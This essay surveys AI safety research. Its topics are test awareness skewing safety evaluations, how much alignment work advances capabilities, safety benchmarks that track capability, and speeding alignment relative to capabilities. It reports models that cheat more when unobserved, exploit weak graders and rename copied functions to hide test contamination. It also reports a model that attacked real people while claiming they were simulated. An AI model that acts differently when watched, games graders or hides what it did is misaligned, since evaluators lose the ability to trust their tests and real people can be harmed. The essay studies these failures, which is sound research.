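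Test awareness matters because a safety test is supposed to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind only measure that altered behavior more precisely. Researchers could compare the runs in which the model was suspicious with those in which it wasn't, but there may be too few of the latter. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 40 runs remain for comparison. If the model misbehaves in 1% of such runs, the developer should expect 0.4 cases and will most likely see none.

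However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Cheema distinguishes awareness from invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Tests of an aware but invariant model would still give useful results. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

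A small experiment on a related model suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
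|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. A developer who had only the results with the line would conclude that cheating had fallen by 46 percentage points from one version to the next, when it fell by only 23 points without the line. Even the 34% may underestimate how often the newer model ordinarily cheats, because the model could have recognised the trap without help.

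Peralice calls these results very tentative because the research took only a couple of days, but a further check supports them. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments in a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable grader. Peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

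*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, and an incorrect description shifted it in the opposite direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

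Models may respond mainly to what they think the evaluator wants, which would reconcile the two results. In the added line, peralice stated that the environment was a benchmark and gave a rough idea of what it measured. If this explanation is right, developers can't correct their results by assuming that models behave, say, 10% worse in real use, because the error could go either way, depending on what the model guessed.

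Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

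Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such behaviour at least shows what the model is capable of. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion, since the model may be behaving well because it is being tested.

More realistic tests help somewhat. AISI extended Petri, the auditing tool used in the August study, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models were then substantially less likely to consider that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a similar setting to see whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. But a realistic test has to fool the model, and this becomes harder as models get better at telling tests from real use.

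The other option is to rely less on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology wants control of AI systems to depend more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and plans for handling incidents. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows the value of data from real use. However, developers get this data only after deploying the model, and the monitors that would limit any harm are becoming less effective.

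### Why capabilities are easier to measure

Test awareness worsens a problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe: alignment researchers have to rely on proxies, while capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want.

The two fields also involve different kinds of claim. Solving a new and difficult mathematics problem once is enough to show that a model can solve it. When a model behaves well in a test, the result shows only that it can behave well, which hardly anybody doubted. The developer wants to know that it won't behave badly in millions of other situations, and no single result can show that.

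Suppose that a model passes all of $n$ independent tests, and that $p$ is its true rate of failure. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. That rate may be acceptable for sycophancy but not for attempts to disable a company's security. The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the model can tell tests from real use, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

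Capability tests can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions in training or may deliberately do badly. But capabilities researchers usually find out soon, when users try the model on their own work, and can then correct the mistake easily. Alignment researchers may not learn that a test misled them until there is an accident.

A stronger model gives capabilities researchers gains they can measure almost at once. It gives alignment researchers a more relevant subject, but its good behaviour may be harder to interpret than its predecessor's. This weakens the argument that the safety knowledge gained from stronger models will justify building them. Such models are still useful as subjects, since researchers can't study test awareness in a model that has none.

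### Slower feedback

The automated research of 2026 has depended on quick results. In the August study, each agent could learn from about 30 results in a row within 48 hours. Agents would not be able to work at that pace when studying the failures that Chen and colleagues warn about, because those failures appear slowly.

If a model starts hiding its mistakes only on the third day of a project, thirty successive attempts at a repair would take at least 90 days of testing, instead of two days for the whole search. Agents could test many methods in parallel, but each agent would still have to wait three days for a result. To measure a failure that occurs in a few percent of runs, the agents might also need 100 runs of each method, or 300 days of model time per method.

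Capabilities researchers face some of the same delay when they train models for long projects, but they can often score partial progress, such as how many parts of a program already work. Alignment researchers can learn much less from two days of good behaviour if the failure depends on something that builds up, such as a record of mistakes that the model would have to admit.

Researchers might shorten each test to an hour by starting the model near the end of a prepared three-day record. But the record would have to be convincing, because a model that notices it didn't write the earlier work may suspect a test.

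## How alignment work ends up advancing capabilities

Alignment researchers produce techniques, findings and tools that people can also use to make AI more capable. A company may adopt an alignment technique because customers like the result, or reuse an alignment research agent for capabilities work by giving it a different benchmark. Revenue from a safer product can pay for the next model, and a partial fix can lead a developer to go ahead with a system that is still dangerous.

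### A technique finds another use

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a step towards harder alignment methods such as debate, which also have to learn from expensive human judgements. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before then thought this kind of training was impractical. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

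In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argues that RLHF research was worth doing despite its effect on capabilities. Researchers have to solve the basic problems before they can see which harder ones remain, and RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic failures, such as a model that misleads the people judging it. He thinks the effect on capabilities was small, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it affected their profits. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which at 0.3% would be about three days over three years.

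A critic in the comments estimated a much larger effect, about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that people were mostly reacting to a free, easy-to-use chatbot after failing to notice how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

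Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough test of the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the older model. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

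The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought the extra money might take a week or two off the time to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected this money to go more directly into building AGI. Both estimates are guesses, and nobody can check them because we can't observe what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF.

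Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if somebody would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but the point about timing also applies to the harm, since the work may have led to ChatGPT being released sooner.

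Christiano's own doubts seem more damaging to his case. Most of the work he hoped would follow RLHF did not succeed on GPT-3-sized models. He had expected debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models. He called this the most compelling argument that the RLHF work had little positive impact.

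Findings from alignment research can advance capabilities, as its techniques can. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers who found a way for models to handle longer texts wrote that they could not have done it without inspiration from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental advances add much to overall progress, because so many other people are trying to improve capabilities.

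### A research tool works on any score

Capabilities researchers can use hill-climbing agents like those in the April and August studies. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a similar job with benchmarks of general ability. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to train a small open model for one benchmark, in an area such as competition mathematics, coding or medical advice. It had to find its own data and choose its own method. The study paired each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 tasks.

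| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model, given only the question | 7.5% |
| Untrained base model, shown a few examples | 18.1% |
| Base model trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.1% |

The agent tripled the base model's score, but most of that improvement may have come from teaching the model to answer in the right format. Showing the model a few examples, without any training, produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The agents did better on some narrow targets. One of them trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to get 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for a much wider range of uses, so this doesn't mean the agent was better at training models in general.

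Progress was quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about six months later. These March 2026 results are already old. In November, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) described training agents specifically for this kind of work.

Rank and colleagues published their benchmark a month before Anthropic's April study, so capabilities researchers did not need an alignment team to give them the idea. An alignment team could still help them by building a better version. One OpenAI model averaged 19.7% in the company's own agent software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. If software can make this much difference, improving it for alignment research could also advance capabilities considerably.

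Safeguards against cheating are a likely example of alignment work that also advances capabilities. Opus 4.6 had the best average score on PostTrainBench, but the judge also flagged it most often for using test material in training, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, it renamed functions in copied problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Alignment researchers need monitors that catch this, and so does anyone who wants an agent to improve a model's real abilities instead of its test scores.

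### A safer product brings in money

Businesses don't want a model that ignores instructions or insults customers. A method that makes a model more dependable therefore tends to make it more profitable, and the developer can spend the extra money on a larger model. Competitors may respond too. Guest and colleagues mention reports that, after ChatGPT came out, Google's parent company, Alphabet, declared a "code red" and shifted its attention to AI products.

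Alignment work can advance capabilities by leading companies to use AI more widely, even if the method leaves the model's abilities unchanged. A company that trusts its model not to leak private data will use it in more places. Interpretability tools could remove a legal obstacle to using AI in countries that require companies to explain automated decisions.

Some money meant for alignment may also go directly into capabilities research. The two fields need the same computers and mostly the same skills, and reasonable people disagree about which projects count as safety work, so an applicant can present a capabilities project as alignment. Guest and colleagues think this is most likely when a funder hands out large sums under a vague definition of safety. They suggest asking applicants to explain in detail how their project reduces risk, then having experts look for flaws in the explanation.

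Warning about AI's dangers can also attract people who want to build it, since those who argue that AI could be catastrophic usually also argue that it could be extremely powerful. Concern about the risks contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2023, however, the public was already hearing so much about AI's potential that Guest and colleagues expected further warnings to draw in few more builders.

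### A partial fix makes a risky system seem ready

A fix may work on current models but fail on more capable ones. If it removes visible problems, people may conclude that AI is under control and stop preparing for worse problems. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky that Microsoft did not use RLHF to curb its Bing chatbot's behavior. The chatbot's threats and insults did little harm and made many more people aware of alignment problems. Christiano doubts that superficial problems push people to find deep solutions, and points out that developers can usually hide such problems by other means if RLHF isn't available.

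Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. This can happen even when everyone judges the risk correctly, because the developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

For example, suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from releasing a model and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. If $p$ is the probability of a catastrophe, the developer gains on average when

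$$p \times 100 < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 10\%.$$

Suppose society as a whole would gain $50 billion but lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe. For society, the release is worthwhile only when

$$p \times 5000 < 50, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1\%.$$

The developer withholds the model when the risk is 20%. An alignment team then reduces the risk to 5%. The developer now expects to gain $5 billion by releasing the model, but the expected loss to society is $200 billion. The team has made the model safer but left the world worse off, because the developer now has a reason to release it. If the team had reduced the risk to 0.5%, both the developer and society would have expected to gain from the release.

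A developer can make the same calculation before a model exists. If it is unsure whether it can control its next system, it may start training once it has a partial solution, in which case the alignment work directly brings forward a more capable model. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing so that a regulator can refuse releases that would benefit only the developer.

Even a complete solution to alignment could be harmful, because a perfectly obedient system would obey a tyrant. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) acknowledges that some alignment work may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods to control what a model will discuss. Neither paper treats these risks as a reason to give up alignment research.

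### Measuring the spillover

Researchers can report how much a method changes general ability alongside how much it improves safety, as the August study did with its capability check. Readers then need to know how much safety would normally improve with that much extra ability. Suppose that, across existing models, a safety score usually rises by half a point for every point of general ability. If a new method raises ability by 4 points and safety by 5, the part of the safety gain that the trend doesn't explain is

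$$5 - 0.5 \times 4 = 3.$$

If safety had risen by only 2 points, the developer could have got the same result by making an ordinary improvement to the model.

This calculation depends on the choice of safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether many common ones merely track capability.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
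2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that best captured the differences between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $m$ models with no ties, it is

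$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}.$$

For example, if two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the second and third, the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones give −100%.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used to study scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
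| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

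Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this standard several of the safety benchmarks were in effect capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the benchmarks they studied. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, differ greatly in how closely they track accuracy itself. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had 20.1%. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But in the version of the Brier score that Ren and colleagues break down, where lower is better, the first gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets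 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a better score only because the second model is right more often.

A high correlation describes a pattern across models that differ in many ways. A particular safety method might still make one model more truthful without making it more capable, so the correlation doesn't prove that the method is worthless. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark such as the Brier score can be useful for comparing methods on the same model. They doubt that people will keep using it that way, because researchers in an earlier field proposed scores that controlled for capability and their successors gradually returned to ones that didn't.

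A strong negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 couldn't do. The correlation for WMDP reflects this kind of danger. The correlation for sycophancy is more useful to alignment researchers because it suggests that they can't just wait for better models to solve sycophancy.

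Correlations from a small number of models are also unreliable. If capability and safety were unrelated, a sample of 26 models would still show a correlation beyond about 39% in either direction one time in 20 by chance. The strongest results in the table are well outside this range, but the ones for discrimination and jailbreaks aren't.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, encountered this problem in their work on safety benchmarks for agents. Among the first seven models they tested, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Across all 18 models they eventually tested, the correlation was 2%. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 50% in either direction.

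They also found that whether one benchmark, R-Judge, appeared to track capability depended on how it was scored. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The correlation between models' scores and their general knowledge was 71% when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 16% when it counted only the safe ones. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

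These results are a problem for any rule based on the correlation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. Whether a project passes could depend on which models were tested. An applicant could also choose a benchmark with a low correlation and still develop a method that makes models much more capable.

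### Avoiding side effects, and what it costs

In 2022, supporters of an approach they called pragmatic AI safety argued that safety research should advance capabilities as little as possible. They believed this was easy in more than a dozen areas. One was adversarial robustness, which means resisting inputs designed to fool a model. Hardly any papers on it had made models more accurate.

They also suggested narrowing goals that mix safety with capability. For example, making a model truthful can mean giving it more accurate beliefs, making its confidence match its accuracy, or making it report what it believes. They classed accuracy as a capability and recommended that safety researchers work on the other two.

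Their rule allowed exceptions. They thought there would be more reason to accept capabilities advances if safety research ever became impossible without them. They also recognised that safety itself helps to sell AI, but considered it self-defeating to stop safety work for that reason. They opposed spending years on general capabilities to start on a safety problem later.

Christiano thinks that alignment researchers would lose too much by avoiding useful work. If they stayed away from every problem whose solution might improve a product, they would get little practice at engineering and would probably struggle to make their own methods work when needed. He compares this avoidance to opposing improvements in the tax system so that people will resent taxes more. He also worries that holding back a technique such as RLHF would lead people to underestimate existing models. When somebody finally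 used the technique, people would discover the models' abilities all at once, and progress might be more abrupt.

A critic replied that this last point assumes people would rush ahead after the discovery, when they could decide not to. Restraint is possible, but the reaction to ChatGPT doesn't make it look likely.

Guest and colleagues take a position between these two. They advise governments and charities to start with the projects that reduce risk the most relative to how much they increase usefulness, since companies already have good reasons to make their products useful. As funders spend more, they will run out of the best projects and have to consider ones with larger side effects. This approach seems more practical than a ban, especially for automated alignment research. An agent must be capable to carry out alignment experiments, so a strict ban would forbid it before anyone could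 weigh its benefits. The dispute over whether to improve models' conceptual reasoning raises the same difficulty.

### Telling the two kinds of research apart

Guest and colleagues' advice requires predicting a project's effects, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks is usually too hard. Important discoveries often prove useful in unexpected fields, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all living things. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects would be good. Those who think alignment is extremely difficult may regard most current work on it as useless or harmful.

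Ngo therefore proposes judging research by its approach. He asks whether it tries to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. He also asks whether it tries to make something work or to understand how it works, in particular how the model thinks and not only how it behaves. He classes research as alignment when it studies worst cases and seeks understanding, and as capabilities when it improves average performance through engineering. He thinks most machine learning research is neither, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and has little effect on general ability.

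One commenter objected that researchers know their own goals better than the eventual effects of their work, so it would be simpler to define alignment research as work mainly aimed at making AI aligned. Ngo replied that the work of some people training the largest models at an AI company might then qualify, because they want to study those models for safety. He also feared that funders would start rewarding people for expressing the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that funders should judge how useful a proposal is, but had meant the definition as advice to researchers about what to work on.

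Ngo's approach gives some odd results. The August agents repaired alignment failures by engineering higher average scores, which puts their work close to the capabilities end of his scale. Interpretability is near the other end, even though it helped inspire the work on longer texts. Ngo accepts that much research will have both uses. His two questions are probably more useful for predicting what companies will neglect than for predicting side effects.

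### When alignment improves performance

The alignment tax is the money, time or performance that developers give up to make a system aligned. Some alignment researchers hope for a negative alignment tax, in which a method makes a system more capable by making it more aligned. They argue that companies will build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, so the safest methods are the ones companies can't do without. On this view, a capability externality may be part of why companies adopt a safety method.

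Their main example is RLHF, which companies adopted quickly because it made models both more useful and less toxic. They also cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons in writing before it answers. It did about four times better than its predecessor on a difficult jailbreak test. They credit this improvement to rewarding each step of the reasoning, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way.

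The RLHF example combines two kinds of training. Teaching a model to answer questions well makes it more useful, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it slightly less useful. The product can still be better overall. The August repairs look like an ordinary case of safety work reducing capability, since they seem to have made the models worse at following instructions.

Another commenter pointed out that people use "alignment tax" to mean different things. Alignment research may make AI more useful on average, which is a negative tax, while a safe version of very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. In that case, a negative tax on today's products is little evidence about the systems that worry people most. If the methods also make those systems arrive sooner, developers will have less time to do the extra work of making them safe.

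The researchers who proposed the idea had surveyed more than a hundred people with grants for alignment work. Respondents generally disagreed with the claim that people should avoid any alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. That standard would rule out almost all alignment research, so the result shows only that few respondents held an extreme view.

### Choosing what to publish

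Researchers can also limit spillover after they make a discovery. If a finding could also speed up dangerous capabilities, Guest and colleagues suggest considering whether to share it only with people who work on safeguards. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum had expressed some intention to help organisations exchange such information. But other scientists can't check or build on a result they haven't seen, and Guest and colleagues expect that secrecy will often be the wrong choice.

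Withholding alignment work helps only until somebody else has the same idea. Christiano thought it was unrealistic to rely on nobody else thinking of RLHF. A less drastic option is to publish with a warning. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI. This wouldn't stop anyone, but it would make researchers consider misuse before publishing.

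Restricting access makes more sense for a dataset that is expensive to recreate. LMCA, the collection of rated arguments by Cooper and colleagues, for example, contains expert ratings that a developer could use to train a model as well as to test one. A team with such a dataset could give it only to people who apply and agree to conditions. This would slow unwanted uses and help keep the answers out of training data, where they would spoil the test. But outsiders would find it harder to check the ratings.

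Whether to release code depends on what others already have. The code that Wen and colleagues released in April probably gave capabilities researchers little, because Rank and colleagues had already shown how to set agents to work on ordinary benchmarks. A team that finds a much better way to run such agents will have a harder decision, because people trying to reproduce its alignment results will need the same code as those trying to build a stronger model.

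## Whether alignment can be sped up more than capabilities

Keeping a research agent private limits who can use it, but AI will speed up both alignment and capabilities research whatever alignment researchers publish. People who want differential acceleration hope it will speed up alignment more. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the work of making AI safe is research, as a toy model shows.

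Suppose a dangerous level of capability is $T$ years away at today's pace. AI help makes capabilities research $c$ times as fast, so the danger arrives after $T/c$ years. If alignment researchers work $a$ times as fast as they do today, they will by then have done

$$\frac{T}{c} \times a = T \times \frac{a}{c}$$

present-day years of work. With $T = 4$, $a = 3$ and $c = 2$, they get through six years' worth of work instead of four. But some safety work needs calendar time. A legislature won't pass a law three times as fast because researchers have better assistants, so people who want a law have two years left instead of four.

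| Alignment speed-up ($a$) | Capabilities speed-up ($c$) | Alignment work done in time | Calendar time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 2 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |

A single project would change these numbers only slightly. Starting from $a = 3$ and $c = 2$, suppose a new dataset makes alignment research 10% faster and capabilities research 1% faster. Alignment work rises from 6 years to about 6.5, and the available calendar time falls by about a week. If the dataset instead makes capabilities research 5% faster, alignment work still rises to about 6.3 years, but the calendar time falls by about five weeks.

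The model leaves out how much alignment work is needed, and six years is little better than four if the problem takes twenty. In the model, a careless year of research also counts the same as a careful one, and people can divide research up freely. In an example from the Effective Altruism Forum, aligning a powerful system takes 1,000 person-years. People can share out 900 of them, but the other 100 form four chains of sequential work that each take 25 years. If the danger is 30 years away, a project that completes 200 of the shareable person-years but brings the danger forward by six years does more harm than good, since nobody can finish a 25-year chain in 24 years. AI could shorten such chains by thinking faster than people, except where each step has to wait for a long experiment or for a person to understand the previous step.

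### Two feedback loops

In reality, $a$ and $c$ would change as AI improves. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI does more of the capabilities research, which produces even more capable AI. In the other, people use AI labour to get better at making AI safe, and can then safely use more of that labour. He is most afraid that the capabilities loop will accelerate sharply while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. In the toy model, if $c$ reached 10 while $a$ stayed at 1, alignment researchers would have about five months.

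Even a small amount of work that only people can do limits $a$. If people have to do a share $h$ of alignment research at their present speed and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast, then

$$a = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

If people have to do a fifth of the work, $a$ can't exceed 5, however fast the AI is (this is Amdahl's law). Capabilities research has bottlenecks too, including computing time for experiments. Carlsmith also finds it somewhat reassuring that capabilities researchers need to judge AI's work as well, so trouble with evaluation will slow both fields. He expects it to slow alignment more, because more of alignment research is conceptual.

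### The case for aiming the help

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, sets out a plan for using AI labour in a hurry. They define deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, making strategic decisions and handling outside risks, such as another company's misaligned AI. They consider this very dangerous in a rush and would much rather have more time, but they think it is probably the best option left for a developer that can't get it.

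Greenblatt and Stastny want developers to defer to the weakest models that can do all of the safety work, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. But even these models would have to answer philosophical and strategic questions whose answers nobody can check, and companies have stronger reasons to train models to write code. If conceptual skill lags behind, a developer has to wait for a model that is better at everything before it has one that is good enough at philosophy, and that model is more likely to scheme. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to become capable of this work earlier, relative to when it becomes dangerous in other ways.

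They admit that this might somewhat speed up AI in general. Making models more useful at everything clearly would, and they think safety researchers should rarely spend their time on it. They also expect the balance to improve as AI labour becomes plentiful, because they think safety work gains more than capabilities work from extra thinking relative to extra computing. That is a guess about research not yet done, and alignment experiments also need chips. When Chen and colleagues searched for repairs to larger models, each agent had eight GPUs for a week.

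Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the field, has suggested improving AI's strategic competence. He hopes that AI systems that understand the situation well could help people arrange a pause, which wouldn't require solving alignment for much stronger systems. He also says the systems would have to be aligned already, and improving their strategy could make things worse.

Caspar Oesterheld, who helped build the Conceptual Reasoning Index, describes his approach on a page for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He looks for skills in AI models that would help people make good decisions about AI, but that companies' ordinary training won't improve much or may even damage by making models sycophantic. Most of the work is making datasets and testing training ideas. Cooper and colleagues, including Oesterheld, argue that once AI can do risk-reducing work as well as human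 experts, it may produce far more of it than people do. In their view, whether the risks are dealt with in time could therefore depend heavily on how early that happens relative to the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

Mathematics may be another such skill. A May 2026 essay argued that AI help with theory benefits safety more than capabilities, and that hardly anyone was building the tools to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. The claim about theory is plausible for alignment approaches that rely on proofs, but few people work on them.

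### Do the two fields need the same skills?

In 2026, a critic on LessWrong challenged the idea of speeding up skills useful for alignment. The critic wasn't certain that such work does harm, but thought it a poor choice when other alignment research looked just as promising and less risky.

According to the critic, much the same weaknesses limit AI in both alignment and capabilities research. Models reason badly about messy questions and become unreliable where there is no known answer. Like an alignment researcher, a capabilities researcher who wants to give models a lasting memory has to choose between half-formed ideas, so a model that gets better at this for alignment would probably get better at it for capabilities. Narrow improvements can also spread unexpectedly. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics, and prompting models to "think step by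 step" seemed harmless before it helped inspire today's reasoning models.

A researcher who builds datasets for conceptual reasoning argued in reply that the critic conflates philosophy with creativity. In mathematics, a developer can let a model make a billion attempts and reward the one that succeeds in a surprising new way, because a program can recognise success. No program can recognise success in philosophy, so the same training would mostly reward noise or arguments that fool the grader. Someone who wanted more inventive AI researchers would train them on mathematics and AI experiments, and would have little use for a philosophy dataset.

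The reply concedes that new training techniques usually work in more than one field, which is a reason to work on data instead. For example, philosophers could wear microphones to record their discussions. Capabilities researchers had often told the author that such data was too far from what customers do with models to help much. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from people who train models and would like them to improve.

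The reply also gives the example of Ainu, a language of northern Japan with few living speakers. One of those speakers could probably make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them noticeably better at it in English. So a skill can be neglected and easy to improve, yet have little effect on anything else, which the critic doubted. The example is weaker evidence about philosophy, because a language is easier to separate from a model's other abilities than a way of reasoning is. A model that learns to reject bad arguments about consciousness may also learn to reject a bad explanation of a failed experiment.

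Some apparent gains in philosophy might come from skills the model already has. The reply reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 sometimes chose an action "because 0>1" during work on decision theory, an error its author couldn't remember these models making in ordinary mathematics. Getting a model to apply its existing arithmetic skills to decision theory would not improve its arithmetic elsewhere.

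The results so far are mixed. Several companies' strongest general models were not their best on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which suggests that conceptual skill is partly separate. Yet when Goel and colleagues trained a model to plan medical research, it also got better at planning machine-learning research. Neither result measures how much training in philosophy improves AI research. A fairly small experiment could test this by fine-tuning a model on rated arguments and comparing it with the original on a benchmark of capabilities research. If the critic is right, the fine-tuned model should be better at both conceptual reasoning and capabilities research.

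### The redundancy argument

Even if the skills transfer, an outside group may be too small to make a difference to capabilities. AI companies already work extremely hard on coding, mathematics and AI research, so they would soon make most of the same gains in those skills without an alignment dataset. They put much less effort into conceptual reasoning, so the dataset can add more there.

Suppose companies have 1,000 people improving models' skill at AI research and ten improving their conceptual reasoning. Ten outsiders join the second group, and a tenth of what they achieve carries over to AI research. The effort on conceptual reasoning doubles, while the effort on AI research rises by the equivalent of one person, or 0.1%. If nine-tenths carried over, the increase would still be only 0.9%. In this example, the outsiders do little harm mainly because the companies' own effort is so large,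 and weak transfer reduces the harm further.

In an earlier discussion, a commenter reasoned similarly and guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

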